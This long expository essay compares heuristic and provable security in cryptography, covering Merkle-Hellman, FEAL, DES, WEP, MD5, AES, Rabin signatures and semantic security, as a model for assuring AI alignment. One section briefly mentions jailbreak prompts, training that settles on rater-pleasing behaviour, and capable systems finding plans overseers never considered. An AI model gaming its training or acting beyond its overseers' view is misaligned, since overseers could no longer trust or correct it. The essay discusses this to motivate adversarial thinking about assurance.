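# Provable and heuristic security in cryptography as a model for AI assurance

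## What a security claim says, and two ways to support it

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep information private and authentic even when someone is trying to defeat them. Cryptographers have two ways to support a claim that a method is secure. Heuristic security is confidence based on expert design and the failure of known attacks. Provable security is a theorem, almost always conditional, that anyone who breaks the method would also have solved a problem that experts believe is hard. Attackers have worked publicly on systems of both kinds since the 1970s, leaving a long record of how well each kind of support has held up. That record interests AI safety researchers, who disagree about whether developers should have to prove that powerful AI systems will behave as intended.

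### Ciphers, keys, signatures and hash functions

A cipher is a pair of procedures, one that turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and one that turns it back. Both procedures also take a key. The Caesar cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet, and the key is the number of places, so the key 3 turns THIS into WKLV. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, in *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, explain the practical reason for having a key by comparing it to the combination of a resettable lock. Anyone can buy the lock and study the mechanism, and an owner who suspects a leak changes the combination and keeps the lock.

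In symmetric cryptography, the sender and the receiver share a key, which they have to exchange in secret beforehand. Each pair of people needs its own key, and a network of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people who all want to talk privately need 499,500 keys. To avoid this problem, Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed public-key cryptography, in which each user has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key decrypts it, and working out the private key from the public one has to be infeasible. It is as if Bob left an open metal box in the street with his combination lock on it. Anyone can put in a letter and snap the lock shut, but only Bob can open it again. Symmetric ciphers are much faster, so in practice people often use a public-key method to send a symmetric key, then encrypt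 their messages with the symmetric cipher.

A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a string from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message. An adversary who produces a valid signature on a message that the signer never signed has forged it. Because messages can be long, signature schemes usually sign a hash of the message instead. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. For the hash functions used in signatures, it must be infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

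### What the adversary knows, and how much work it can do

A usable security claim specifies the adversary's goal, what it can access and how much computing power it has. "This cipher is secure" is too vague to check because it leaves these out.

The standard answer to part of the question about access dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines; the key does stay secret. His argument relied more on the number of people involved than on mathematics. If many officers carry the apparatus, the army risks losing it whenever any of them goes into battle. Modern cryptographers apply the principle by assuming that the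 adversary knows everything about the system except the key. Diffie and Hellman also supported it for a commercial reason, since many business uses need a system that is both public and standard.

The adversary may also have seen messages. The weakest attack uses ciphertext alone, and cryptographers regard a cipher it can break as worthless. In a known-plaintext attack, the adversary has some plaintext and the matching ciphertext. This can easily happen when a company encrypts a press release, sends it to a branch office and publishes it the next morning. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary picks the messages and sees how they encrypt. Diffie and Hellman describe a military case in which a radar identifies a friendly aircraft by sending it a challenge, which the aircraft encrypts and returns. When the aircraft is over enemy territory, the enemy can send its own challenges and collect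 the answers. Requiring resistance to the stronger attacks also makes bad ciphers easier to spot, because a design that looks hard to analyse from ciphertext alone may fail immediately once the analyst can choose the inputs.

Cryptographers measure computing effort in powers of two. A scheme has k bits of security when the best known attack on it takes about 2^k steps. The number 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, and 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. A rich adversary with a million machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, could try 2^64 keys in about 18 seconds. Trying 2^128 keys would take the same machines about eleven trillion years, well over a thousand times the age of the solar system, so brute force is infeasible at 128 bits.

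### Support from failed attacks

The word "known" makes that definition awkward. Menezes and colleagues distinguish a system's work factor, the least work that any method of breaking it would take, from its historical work factor, the least work that today's best methods take. Users care about the work factor, but cryptographers can usually measure just the historical one, which can only fall as methods improve.

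A secure cipher needs many possible keys, but a cipher with many keys can still be easy to break. A substitution cipher, for example, replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a fixed scrambled list. There are 26! such lists, about 4 × 10^26, so trying them all would take about 2^88 steps. But E is the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in the ciphertext probably stands for E, and a patient person can work out the rest by hand.

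Diffie and Hellman recount that sixteenth- and seventeenth-century mathematicians, including the algebraist Cardano, made this mistake when they argued for the strength of ciphers by counting keys. Codebreakers kept reading the ciphers. As a result, mathematical proof fell into disrepute and was replaced by certification by attack, in which skilled cryptanalysts tried to break a cipher under conditions that favoured them. The heuristic approach therefore began partly as a reaction to worthless proofs.

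How strongly a failed attack supports a security claim depends on the attacker's skill. Kerckhoffs complained that French professors were recommending ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He also wrote that during the Russo-Turkish War, an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry in Paris while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the dispatch in a few hours. A cipher like that can go unbroken simply because nobody competent has tried to break it. Menezes and colleagues write more generally that confidence in a scheme grows with time and investigation, but that time counts for little if few people have analysed the scheme carefully. Even after careful analysis, an unforeseen attack remains possible.

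### Support from a theorem, and the one case without conditions

Provable security offers a different kind of evidence for the same claim. For example, the claim might be that no adversary with a chosen-plaintext attack and a realistic budget can read a given cipher. The heuristic argument is that many able people have tried and failed. The provable argument is that any successful attack could be converted into a fast way to solve a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers. This conversion is called a reduction. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides such an argument into an exact description of the system, a definition of the adversary, a list of assumptions, and a proof that the adversary's success would make one of the assumptions false. The theorem covers even attacks that nobody has thought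 of yet, as long as they fit the definition of the adversary.

One famous proof needs no assumption about hard problems. Claude Shannon gave it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) for the one-time pad, a cipher in use since the 1920s.

One encrypted bit is enough to see how it works. Let the message bit m be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The key bit k comes from a fair coin toss, and only the two correspondents know it. The ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose the adversary already thinks "yes" has probability 0.9 and then intercepts c = 1. Either the message was 1 and the key 0, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or the message was 0 and the key 1, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Given what the adversary has seen, the probability of "yes" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.9 again. If c = 0 the sum comes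 out the same way. For any starting probability p the result is

(p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p.

The adversary has learned nothing about the message from the ciphertext, and unlimited computing power would not change that. A longer message needs a fresh coin toss for every bit. Every message of that length then remains possible, because for each one there is exactly one key that would produce the ciphertext.

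Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, and a counting argument shows that no design can avoid this. Suppose a message has n bits and any of the 2^n possible messages might have been sent. An adversary with unlimited computing power can decrypt the ciphertext under every key, and each key gives one message. If there are fewer than 2^n keys, at least one possible message never appears, so the adversary can rule it out and has learned something from the ciphertext. Perfect secrecy therefore needs at least 2^n keys, which means a key of at least n bits. With a 128-bit key and a message of a million characters, almost certainly only one of the decryptions will be sensible text, so the adversary learns nearly everything.

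The correspondents also cannot reuse a pad. If they encrypt m and m′ with the same key bits, an adversary who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels the key and gets m ⊕ m′, which is often enough to recover both messages. They therefore need as much secret key as they will ever have traffic, delivered in advance by someone they trust. The line between Moscow and Washington reportedly used one-time pads for years, with couriers carrying the keys, but few other users could justify the trouble.

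Even this theorem guarantees only what its definition covers. If an adversary flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the decrypted message flips too. Someone who knows that the first twenty bits of a bank's message hold a sum of money can therefore change the sum without being able to read it. This attack doesn't contradict Shannon's result, which is only about secrecy.

### Why almost every other proof is conditional

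Public-key encryption cannot be secure in Shannon's sense, because the adversary has the public key and could in principle encrypt every possible message until one matched the ciphertext. Symmetric ciphers with short keys cannot be either, by the counting argument. The systems in everyday use therefore depend on limits to the adversary's computing power. No one has proved unconditionally that any of them is secure. Such a proof would have to show that every possible method of breaking the system, including methods nobody has invented, takes an enormous number of steps.

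A general proof that ciphers with short keys are safe is difficult because it would also have to prove that P and NP differ, which no one has done. P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Codebreaking is in NP because anyone who guesses a key can quickly check it by running the cipher. If P and NP were the same, no cipher with short keys would stay safe as its keys grew. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* explains that the security of card numbers and passwords online rests on unproved assumptions of this sort.

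A proof that P and NP differ would not give cryptographers all they need, because it would concern the hardest instances of a problem, whereas a cipher is secure only if typical instances are hard. Diffie and Hellman illustrate this with the knapsack problem, in which one is given a list of numbers and a total and must find some of the numbers that add up to the total. In general, this is as hard as any problem in NP. With 100 numbers, there are 2^100 possible selections. But if each number is only 32 bits long, the total is at most 39 bits long, so a vast number of selections share each total, and a computer can find one of them in a morning with about 2^38 guesses.

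In the absence of proofs, as Quanta Magazine puts it, cryptographers hope that the functions that have survived attack are secure. That survival is heuristic evidence, so a scheme with a security proof still depends on expert judgement, but about the underlying assumption rather than the scheme itself. This helps substantially if the assumption is simple, old and shared by many schemes, because people then concentrate their attacks on one question instead of spreading them over hundreds of designs. It helps much less if someone devised the assumption recently to make the proof work.

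### Assurance, and why AI safety invites the comparison

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can inspect, that a system has a stated property. A designer's private certainty does not qualify, even if it is well founded. Both a published history of failed attacks and a theorem can supply assurance, because others can inspect them. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, evaluators can accept proofs that a computer has checked line by line. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, cites a machine-checked model of the software that runs programs on smart cards, which was part of a certification at the scheme's highest level. Koblitz and Menezes add an easily neglected condition, that the assurance given to practitioners should match the theorem's statement exactly.

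An alignment method is a training or oversight technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a system, and further training makes the system more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Assurance for such a method would be inspectable evidence that the resulting system does what people intended, including in situations that no tester tried.

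That last requirement makes cryptography look relevant to AI. A bridge engineer can ask how often a dangerous wind will blow, because the wind doesn't depend on where the bridge is weak, whereas a cryptanalyst deliberately looks for weaknesses. If one input in 2^60 breaks a system and there is an efficient way to find it, its rarity offers no protection. AI systems face similar searches. People hunt for prompts that get a model to ignore its training. Training itself searches an enormous range of possible models for ones that score well, and it can settle on behaviour that pleases the raters but isn't what they wanted. A capable system looking for ways to reach a goal may also find plans that its overseers never considered. In all these cases, the search may find inputs that the designer overlooked, and a good average on test cases is little evidence of how the system will handle them. Some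 researchers conclude that AI safety needs the habits of mind of people who work in security.

Cryptographers can define a break precisely, for example as an adversary learning a secret bit or forging a signature. The comparison with AI is strained in one respect, because nobody has yet defined "what the developers intend" with anything like that precision, and a theorem about an alignment method needs such a definition.

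## Ciphers built on expert judgement and how they broke, 1976 to 2005

Most ciphers adopted between 1976 and 2005 had no proof of security. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, wrote that the designers of the previous fifteen years had relied on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments". Cryptanalysts broke some of those designs within a few years, while others have withstood every attack tried so far.

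### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one of the first two public-key systems on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The other was RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. The knapsack system's great attraction was speed. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* reports that it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA at the key sizes people then thought safe.

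The receiver starts with an easy knapsack, a private list such as 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number is larger than the sum of the ones before it. To disguise the list, the receiver picks a secret modulus larger than its sum, here 29, and a secret multiplier, here 10. The receiver multiplies each private number by 10, keeps the remainder after division by 29, and publishes the resulting list, 20, 1, 12, 24.

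To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 20 + 12 + 24 = 56. The receiver undoes the disguise by multiplying by 3, because 3 × 10 = 30 leaves remainder 1 on division by 29. Here 56 × 3 = 168, which leaves remainder 23. Since 23 is at least 14, the last bit is 1, leaving 9. Since 9 is at least 7, the third bit is 1, leaving 2. The second bit is 0 because 2 is less than 3, and the remaining 2 makes the first bit 1. An eavesdropper sees only 56 and a list of public numbers with no obvious structure. Real keys had about 100 numbers of around 200 bits each.

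Experts were suspicious of knapsacks from the start, but for several years nobody could break the Merkle-Hellman scheme. Shamir and Zippel's *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (1978) broke a simplified version and reported that the full scheme seemed to resist the attack. Shamir's *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* gave a theoretical argument in the scheme's favour, that under certain assumptions finding the hidden trapdoor was as hard as solving knapsacks in general.

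In April 1982, Adi Shamir "caused a furor" by announcing a fast attack, according to *A Preliminary Report on the Cryptanalysis of Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystems* (Brickell, Davis and Simmons, 1983). The attack finds a substitute for the receiver's secrets that decodes messages just as well.

Dividing the receiver's decoding multiplier by the modulus gives the ratio r = 3/29. Multiplying each public number by r and keeping only the fractional part gives 2/29, 3/29, 7/29 and 14/29, which is the private list divided by 29. Another ratio can substitute for r if each fractional part it produces is larger than the sum of those before it and they all add up to less than 1. In this example, every fraction strictly between 1/10 and 2/19 works, including 4/39. Multiplying the public list by 4 and taking remainders modulo 39 gives 2, 4, 9 and 18. The same step turns the ciphertext 56 into 29,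 which is 18 + 9 + 2 and decodes to 1011 as before.

The attacker still has to find the right region among a huge number of possible ratios. The smallest private numbers are tiny compared with the modulus, so for each matching public number a, the product a × r is just above some whole number k. The ratio r is therefore just above several fractions k/a at once. In Odlyzko's analysis of a list of 100 numbers, five such fractions agree to within about 2^−300, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The attacker searches for the whole numbers k that make them agree. This is an integer programming problem, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Hendrik Lenstra had recently shown how to solve such problems in reasonable time when the number of unknowns is fixed. The attacker does not know which public numbers came from the smallest private ones, but can try every choice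 of five.

Shamir had not solved the general knapsack problem, although press reports said he had, and Lenstra corrected them in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. The general problem still looks intractable. Merkle and Hellman's keys were a special family of instances, and the multiplication did not hide their structure. Lagarias later showed that the share of keys a version of the attack breaks approaches 100% as the list gets longer. Merkle and Hellman had also proposed repeating the multiplication several times, which seemed to hide the structure better, but Ernest Brickell broke that version too.

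### FEAL and differential cryptanalysis

A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a simple scrambling step, called a round. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has sixteen rounds and a 64-bit block. In each round, the cipher applies a function F to the right half of the block and some key bits, XORs the result into the left half, and swaps the halves. The Japanese telephone company NTT used the same layout for FEAL, a cipher meant to run fast on cheap eight-bit microprocessors. The original version of FEAL had four rounds.

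Eli Biham and Adi Shamir broke FEAL and many similar ciphers with a chosen-plaintext attack they called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in selected bits, then follows their difference (XOR) from round to round. The attacker can do this without knowing the key, because key bits XORed into both messages cancel out of the difference, as they do when correspondents reuse a one-time pad.

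The only operation in FEAL that disturbs a difference is the addition of bytes modulo 256. Changing one bit of a number may or may not cause a carry, so the effect on the sum is usually uncertain. The top bit is an exception because any carry out of it is discarded. For example, 200 + 100 gives 44 modulo 256. Flipping the top bit of 200 gives 72, and 72 + 100 is 172. The two sums also differ only in the top bit, and the same would be true with any number in place of 100.

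Biham and Shamir used this fact to find a path through three rounds that a suitable pair follows under every key:

1. The right halves differ in the top bit of each of their four bytes. F always turns that difference into one flipped bit in the first byte of its output and one in the last. The attacker has chosen left halves that differ in exactly those two bits, so the XOR cancels the difference.
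2. After the swap, the right halves are identical. F therefore gives the same output for both, and the second round adds no difference.
3. The original difference now returns to F, which flips the same two bits again.

The attacker therefore knows the exact difference that enters the fourth round, which is the last in four-round FEAL. (FEAL also mixes the data with key bits before the first round and after the last, but only by XOR, so the attacker can allow for it.) The attacker guesses the fourth round's key bits, runs the round backwards on both ciphertexts, and discards the guess if the predicted difference doesn't appear.

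Bert den Boer had already broken FEAL-4 using between 100 and 10,000 chosen plaintexts. Murphy (1990), in *The Cryptanalysis of FEAL-4 with 20 Chosen Plaintexts*, presented a different method that could work with as few as four.

NTT responded to den Boer by doubling the number of rounds. *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) attacked the longer cipher using a six-round path that only one plaintext pair in 128 follows. The attacker encrypts about 1,000 pairs and, for each possible value of the last round's key bits, counts the pairs whose ciphertexts that value would explain. About eight pairs follow the path, and all of them count toward the correct value, while the other pairs add to the counts at random. Knowing the correct value, the attacker can strip off the last round and attack a shorter cipher. The attack program found the whole key in less than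 two minutes on a personal computer.

NTT then introduced a version that could use any even number of rounds. The attack was still faster than trying every key for up to 31 rounds.

### DES under the same attack

DES did much better. Its function F contains eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, where FEAL has additions. The probability of the best path that Biham and Shamir found through DES falls by a factor of about 234 every two rounds, compared with 16 for the path they used on long versions of FEAL. Over thirteen rounds, the probability falls to (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. Their attack on full DES therefore needs about 2^47 chosen plaintexts. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, put that at more than 10^15 bytes, which the victim would have to encrypt for the attacker.

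Almost any change to the design made it weaker. The attack would need only about 2^21 chosen plaintexts with random S-boxes, as few as 2^33 after a change to a single table entry, and as few as 2^38 after reordering the existing S-boxes. This pattern suggests that the designers knew about the attack.

Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed that the team had understood differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. The team kept quiet for eighteen years for reasons of national security. Coppersmith would not say whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack the team knew of.

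IBM had kept its reasons for choosing the tables secret, and many outsiders suspected that the tables concealed a trapdoor. The hidden feature turned out to be a protection, but an outsider in 1985 could not have learned from the published literature that DES had it and its imitators did not. Heuristic evidence for a cipher's security is therefore limited by which attacks its evaluators know about.

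DES ultimately failed because its keys have only 56 bits, a weakness critics had pointed out in public from the beginning. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which exploits XOR relations between plaintext, ciphertext and key bits that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. The next year he used it to recover a DES key from 2^43 known plaintexts. This improved on Biham and Shamir's attack, but few real attackers could collect so much data. The US government withdrew DES as a standard in 2005.

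### WEP and RC4

Wi-Fi's first encryption system, WEP, came out in 1997 and used the RC4 cipher. Ron Rivest designed RC4 in 1987, and his company kept it a trade secret until someone posted the code online in 1994. RC4 stretches a short key into a long stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender XORs with the message. This imitates a one-time pad, so each stream is safe to use only once.

WEP put a changing 24-bit number in front of the secret key to get a new stream for each packet, and sent that number unencrypted. There are fewer than 17 million such numbers, so if a device picks them at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 5,000 packets.

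Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a more damaging flaw in August 2001. RC4 begins by shuffling a table of 256 bytes under the control of the key, and WEP reveals the first three bytes of that key to everyone. Suppose they are 3, 255 and x. An eavesdropper can then work out the first steps of the shuffle by hand. For nearly every x, if the later steps leave three particular table entries alone, the first byte of the stream is

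x + 6 + s (mod 256),

where s is the first byte of the secret key. The entries stay put about 5% of the time, so the formula is right far more often than the 0.4% that chance would give. Nearly every Wi-Fi packet also began with the same known byte, so the eavesdropper could work out the first byte of the stream from the ciphertext, solve for s, and see which value came up most often. The other key bytes follow in the same way.

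Adam Stubblefield, John Ioannidis and Aviel Rubin used the attack to recover the key of a real network that same month. Many products had moved from 40 secret bits to 104, which made brute force 2^64 times harder but barely slowed this attack, because it finds the key one byte at a time. By 2007 researchers could recover a 104-bit key in about a minute.

WEP's designers deserve much of the blame. The web encryption protocol SSL also used RC4, but it hashed its key material first, and this attack did not work against it. RC4 remained in use on the web until 2015, when the Internet's standards body banned it because of other patterns in its output.

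### MD5

Rivest also designed MD5, a hash function with a 128-bit output, and published it in 1992. Every hash function is open to generic attacks, which ignore its internal design. Stevens (2021), in *Selected Areas in Cryptology*, explains that these attacks limit how secure any design can be. For a 128-bit hash, an attacker who tries about 2^64 random messages will probably find a collision, meaning two messages with the same output. MD5 would have been as collision-resistant as its output size allowed if no attack could find collisions with less work.

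An early warning about MD5 came in 1996, when Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner function, but only with a starting value that the real hash does not use. Some cryptographers advised switching to other functions, but MD5 stayed in wide use. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced collisions for the full function, and Wang and Hongbo Yu published the method in 2005. The attack took about an hour on a large IBM computer.

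The method is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir had used against another hash function, N-Hash, in 1991. MD5 processes a message in blocks, and each block updates a 128-bit internal state. Wang's team used pairs of messages two blocks long. The first blocks differ in a few bits and leave a small, planned difference in the state, and the second blocks cancel it. Hash functions are in one way easier to attack than ciphers, because they have no secret key. The attacker can compute every intermediate value and adjust the message until the early steps follow the desired path, so only the later steps depend on chance.

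In 2008 a team that included Marc Stevens used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website to ordinary browsers. They did the main computation on about 200 game consoles. Collisions make MD5 unsafe for signatures, but they do little harm to uses that only require it to be infeasible to find an input matching a given output, because that is still infeasible.

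### AES

By the mid-1990s DES needed a replacement, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an open competition. NIST accepted fifteen designs in 1998 and invited everyone, including the rival teams, to attack them. Cryptanalysts broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference where the company presented it. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) a year later. NIST later reused the competition format for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers.

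Differential and linear cryptanalysis were both public by the time Daemen and Rijmen designed AES, so they could design openly against them. *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* (Heys, 2001) calls these the two most significant attacks on block ciphers. An AES S-box turns any given nonzero input difference into any given output difference with probability at most 2^−6. The layer that mixes the bytes ensures that every differential path through four rounds changes the input of at least 25 S-boxes. If the S-boxes are assumed to act independently, a four-round path has probability at most 2^(−6 × 25) = 2^−150. A 128-bit AES block has only 2^128 possible plaintexts, too few for an attacker to expect even one pair that follows the path. A similar calculation rules out simple linear attacks.

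The count of 25 is a theorem, but it falls far short of proving that AES is secure. The resulting bound covers only single paths in two known types of attack, and an attacker might combine many paths or use an entirely different method. Nobody has a reduction showing that breaking AES would solve some older hard problem.

Daemen and Rijmen relied on a safety margin to cover everything the calculation leaves out. With 128-bit keys, the best attack they knew reached six rounds, so they specified ten. Other cryptanalysts reached seven in 2000, which reduced the margin from four rounds to three. Seven is still the limit for attacks that do substantially better than brute force, although an AI model made the seven-round attack somewhat more efficient in 2026.

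Strictly speaking, researchers have broken all ten rounds of AES-128. A 2011 attack finds a 128-bit key in about 2^126 steps, roughly four times faster than trying every key. Schneier explains in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* that academics call any attack faster than brute force a break, even if nobody could carry it out.

### Ciphers that their owners kept secret

While NIST was opening its process to everyone, other standards bodies still kept their algorithms secret. TETRA is a radio system that police forces, railways and power companies use in many countries. The European standards institute ETSI published the main standard in 1995 but withheld the encryption algorithms. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio and published its findings in July 2023. One algorithm, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting.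 That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes.

ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the algorithm's strength. Users could not have found this out. In 2021, other researchers had reported a similar weakness in GEA-1, a secret cipher for mobile data from the late 1990s. GEA-1 had a 64-bit key, but its structure let an attacker recover the key in about 2^40 steps, and the researchers thought this structure was very unlikely to be an accident.

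ETSI has since published the TETRA algorithms. Software updates cannot repair TEA1 itself, so its users have to switch to another algorithm or add a second layer of encryption. The second layer can also have a shortened key. In August 2025, Midnight Blue reported that one such product for TETRA radios reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### What separated the survivors

The knapsack system, FEAL and MD5 were all published and all broken, so publishing a design doesn't make it strong. Publication mainly affects how long a weakness lasts and whom it harms. Shamir broke the knapsack system within about six years of its invention, before many people depended on it. TEA1's flaw lasted 28 years in radios used by emergency services and utilities, although a competent cryptanalyst with the specification would have noticed it quickly. A competition like NIST's goes further because it gives experts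 a reason to examine a design before anyone adopts it, which could have helped Wi-Fi's designers.

A margin of extra rounds helps when each round is strong. A personal computer can break DES cut to eight rounds in two minutes, so the second eight rounds add a lot of security. But with sixteen rounds each, breaking FEAL takes about 2^29 chosen plaintexts and breaking DES takes 2^47. Repeating a weak step may add little security, as Merkle and Hellman found when they repeated their multiplication. A margin is also measured only against the best attack found so far.

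The designers of DES and AES knew about differential cryptanalysis and planned for it, which is the clearest difference between those ciphers and FEAL. Probably the most useful questions to ask about a heuristic design are which attacks its designers had in mind and whether others can check their reasoning. Good answers do not guarantee security, though. MD5 was later broken, even though it came out after Biham and Shamir had published their attacks on hash functions and few people knew more about cryptography than its designer, Rivest.

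All of these comparisons rest on a handful of cases that are not a fair sample. People write about ciphers that break in interesting ways, but they have little to say about a cipher that holds up for thirty years and nothing to say about one that nobody attacks. Counting every academic break as a failure makes the record look even worse, since it puts AES on the same list as FEAL. The AES competition gives a better sample because NIST fixed the list of entries before the public attacks began. Several of the fifteen entries turned out to have serious weaknesses, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the five finalists. Secrecy can also make the record look better than it is, because a government that breaks a cipher has every reason not to reveal it.

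## Security definitions and proofs by reduction, 1979 to 2000

While cryptanalysts were breaking knapsack cryptosystems and block ciphers, a few cryptographers tried to prove theorems that would rule out attacks in advance. By 2000 they had precise definitions of security for encryption and signatures, a standard method of proof, and a way to calculate how much security a given proof guarantees.

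### Rabin's scheme and the attack inside its proof

RSA uses a public modulus n, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor n can break RSA, but nobody has proved the reverse, so there could be a way to break RSA without factoring. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, ruled this out for a closely related system. An RSA user raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by n. In the simplest form of Rabin's system, the power is 2.

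To sign a message in Rabin's system, the signer hashes it to a number c and finds a square root of c modulo n, a number whose square leaves remainder c when divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it. About three numbers in four have no square root, so the signer adds random bits to the message and tries new ones until the hash has a root. Finding the root is easy for someone who knows the two primes whose product is n. Rabin proved that anyone else who can find these roots can also factor n.

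A program that finds square roots modulo 77 can be used to factor 77. Someone picks a random number, say 10, squares it, and gives the program the remainder modulo 77, which is 23. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and nothing about 23 indicates which one was picked. Suppose the program returns 32. Then 32² − 10² = 22 × 42 is a multiple of 77, but neither 22 nor 42 is. One prime factor of 77 must therefore divide 22 and the other must divide 42, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11. The answer 45 also works, but 10 and 67 (which is −10 modulo 77) do not. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so factoring 77 takes two attempts on average.

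The theorem also covers programs that usually fail. If a program finds roots for only one number in a thousand, running it about 2,000 times will factor n. Merkle and Hellman had relied on the difficulty of knapsacks in general, and Shamir broke their scheme without solving the general problem. That can't happen here, because any method of finding roots modulo a particular user's n can be used to factor that n.

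The proof also yields an attack, because the factoring method needs a source of square roots and the signer provides them. If the signer signs numbers directly, an adversary can pick a random x, request a signature on x² modulo n, and get back a root that reveals the factors half the time. Rabin's defence was to have the signer add about 60 random bits to the message and hash the result, so that the adversary has no control over which number the signer takes the root of.

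Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, pointed out that this defence also invalidated the proof. Someone who can forge signatures in the repaired scheme can't necessarily find the root of a number chosen in advance, so the ability to forge may not help with factoring.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest presented a signature scheme that was provably as hard to forge as factoring and also safe against an adversary who chooses what gets signed. Cryptographers had concluded that no scheme could have both properties. If a proof converts any source of forged signatures into a factoring method, it seemed that an adversary could factor by using the signer's genuine signatures in place of the forgeries. Hugh Williams published an argument to that effect in 1980, and the three remark that Rivest had misled him.

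### Defining secrecy

Rabin's theorem concerns an adversary who recovers an entire message, and it assumes the message is a random number. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) objected to both conditions in *Probabilistic Encryption*.

Real messages are rarely random numbers. Suppose a program can decrypt a Rabin ciphertext only when the message is an English sentence. If someone trying to factor n squares a sentence, the program returns the same sentence, which doesn't help. If they square a random number, the program almost certainly returns nothing. The program could decrypt everyone's English messages without helping anyone factor n, so Rabin's theorem doesn't rule it out.

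An adversary may also need only part of a message. Goldwasser and Micali wanted to let people play cards over the telephone, where leaking even a card's colour would spoil the game. An earlier scheme for this had leaked one bit of information about the cards.

They proposed a much stronger requirement, semantic security. An adversary with limited computing power must be unable to work out anything about the message from the ciphertext that it could not have worked out without the ciphertext. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy with a limit on computing power. They also gave a definition in the form of a game, which is easier to use in proofs:

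1. The adversary receives the public key and chooses two messages of the same length.
2. The other player tosses a fair coin to select one of the two messages and encrypts it.
3. The adversary sees the ciphertext and guesses which message it contains.

Random guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers write the adversary's probability of winning as 1/2 + ε. A scheme is secure if ε is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing power. Because the adversary chooses the messages, the game covers every kind of partial information. If ciphertexts revealed whether a message mentioned money, for example, the adversary could win by choosing one message that did and one that did not. Security in this game is equivalent to semantic security, and *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof.

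No deterministic public-key scheme can meet this definition. If a message always encrypts to the same ciphertext, the adversary can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given. It wins every time, so ε is 1/2. The attack is realistic whenever there are few possible messages. For example, an observer of an election could encrypt each candidate's name and compare the results with the encrypted votes. RSA and Rabin's system both fail this way when applied directly to messages.

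Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The public key is n and a number Y that is not a square modulo either of the secret primes. To encrypt the bit b, the sender picks a random r and computes, in the notation of Sako (2005), in *Goldwasser-Micali Encryption Scheme*,

c = Y^b · r² mod n.

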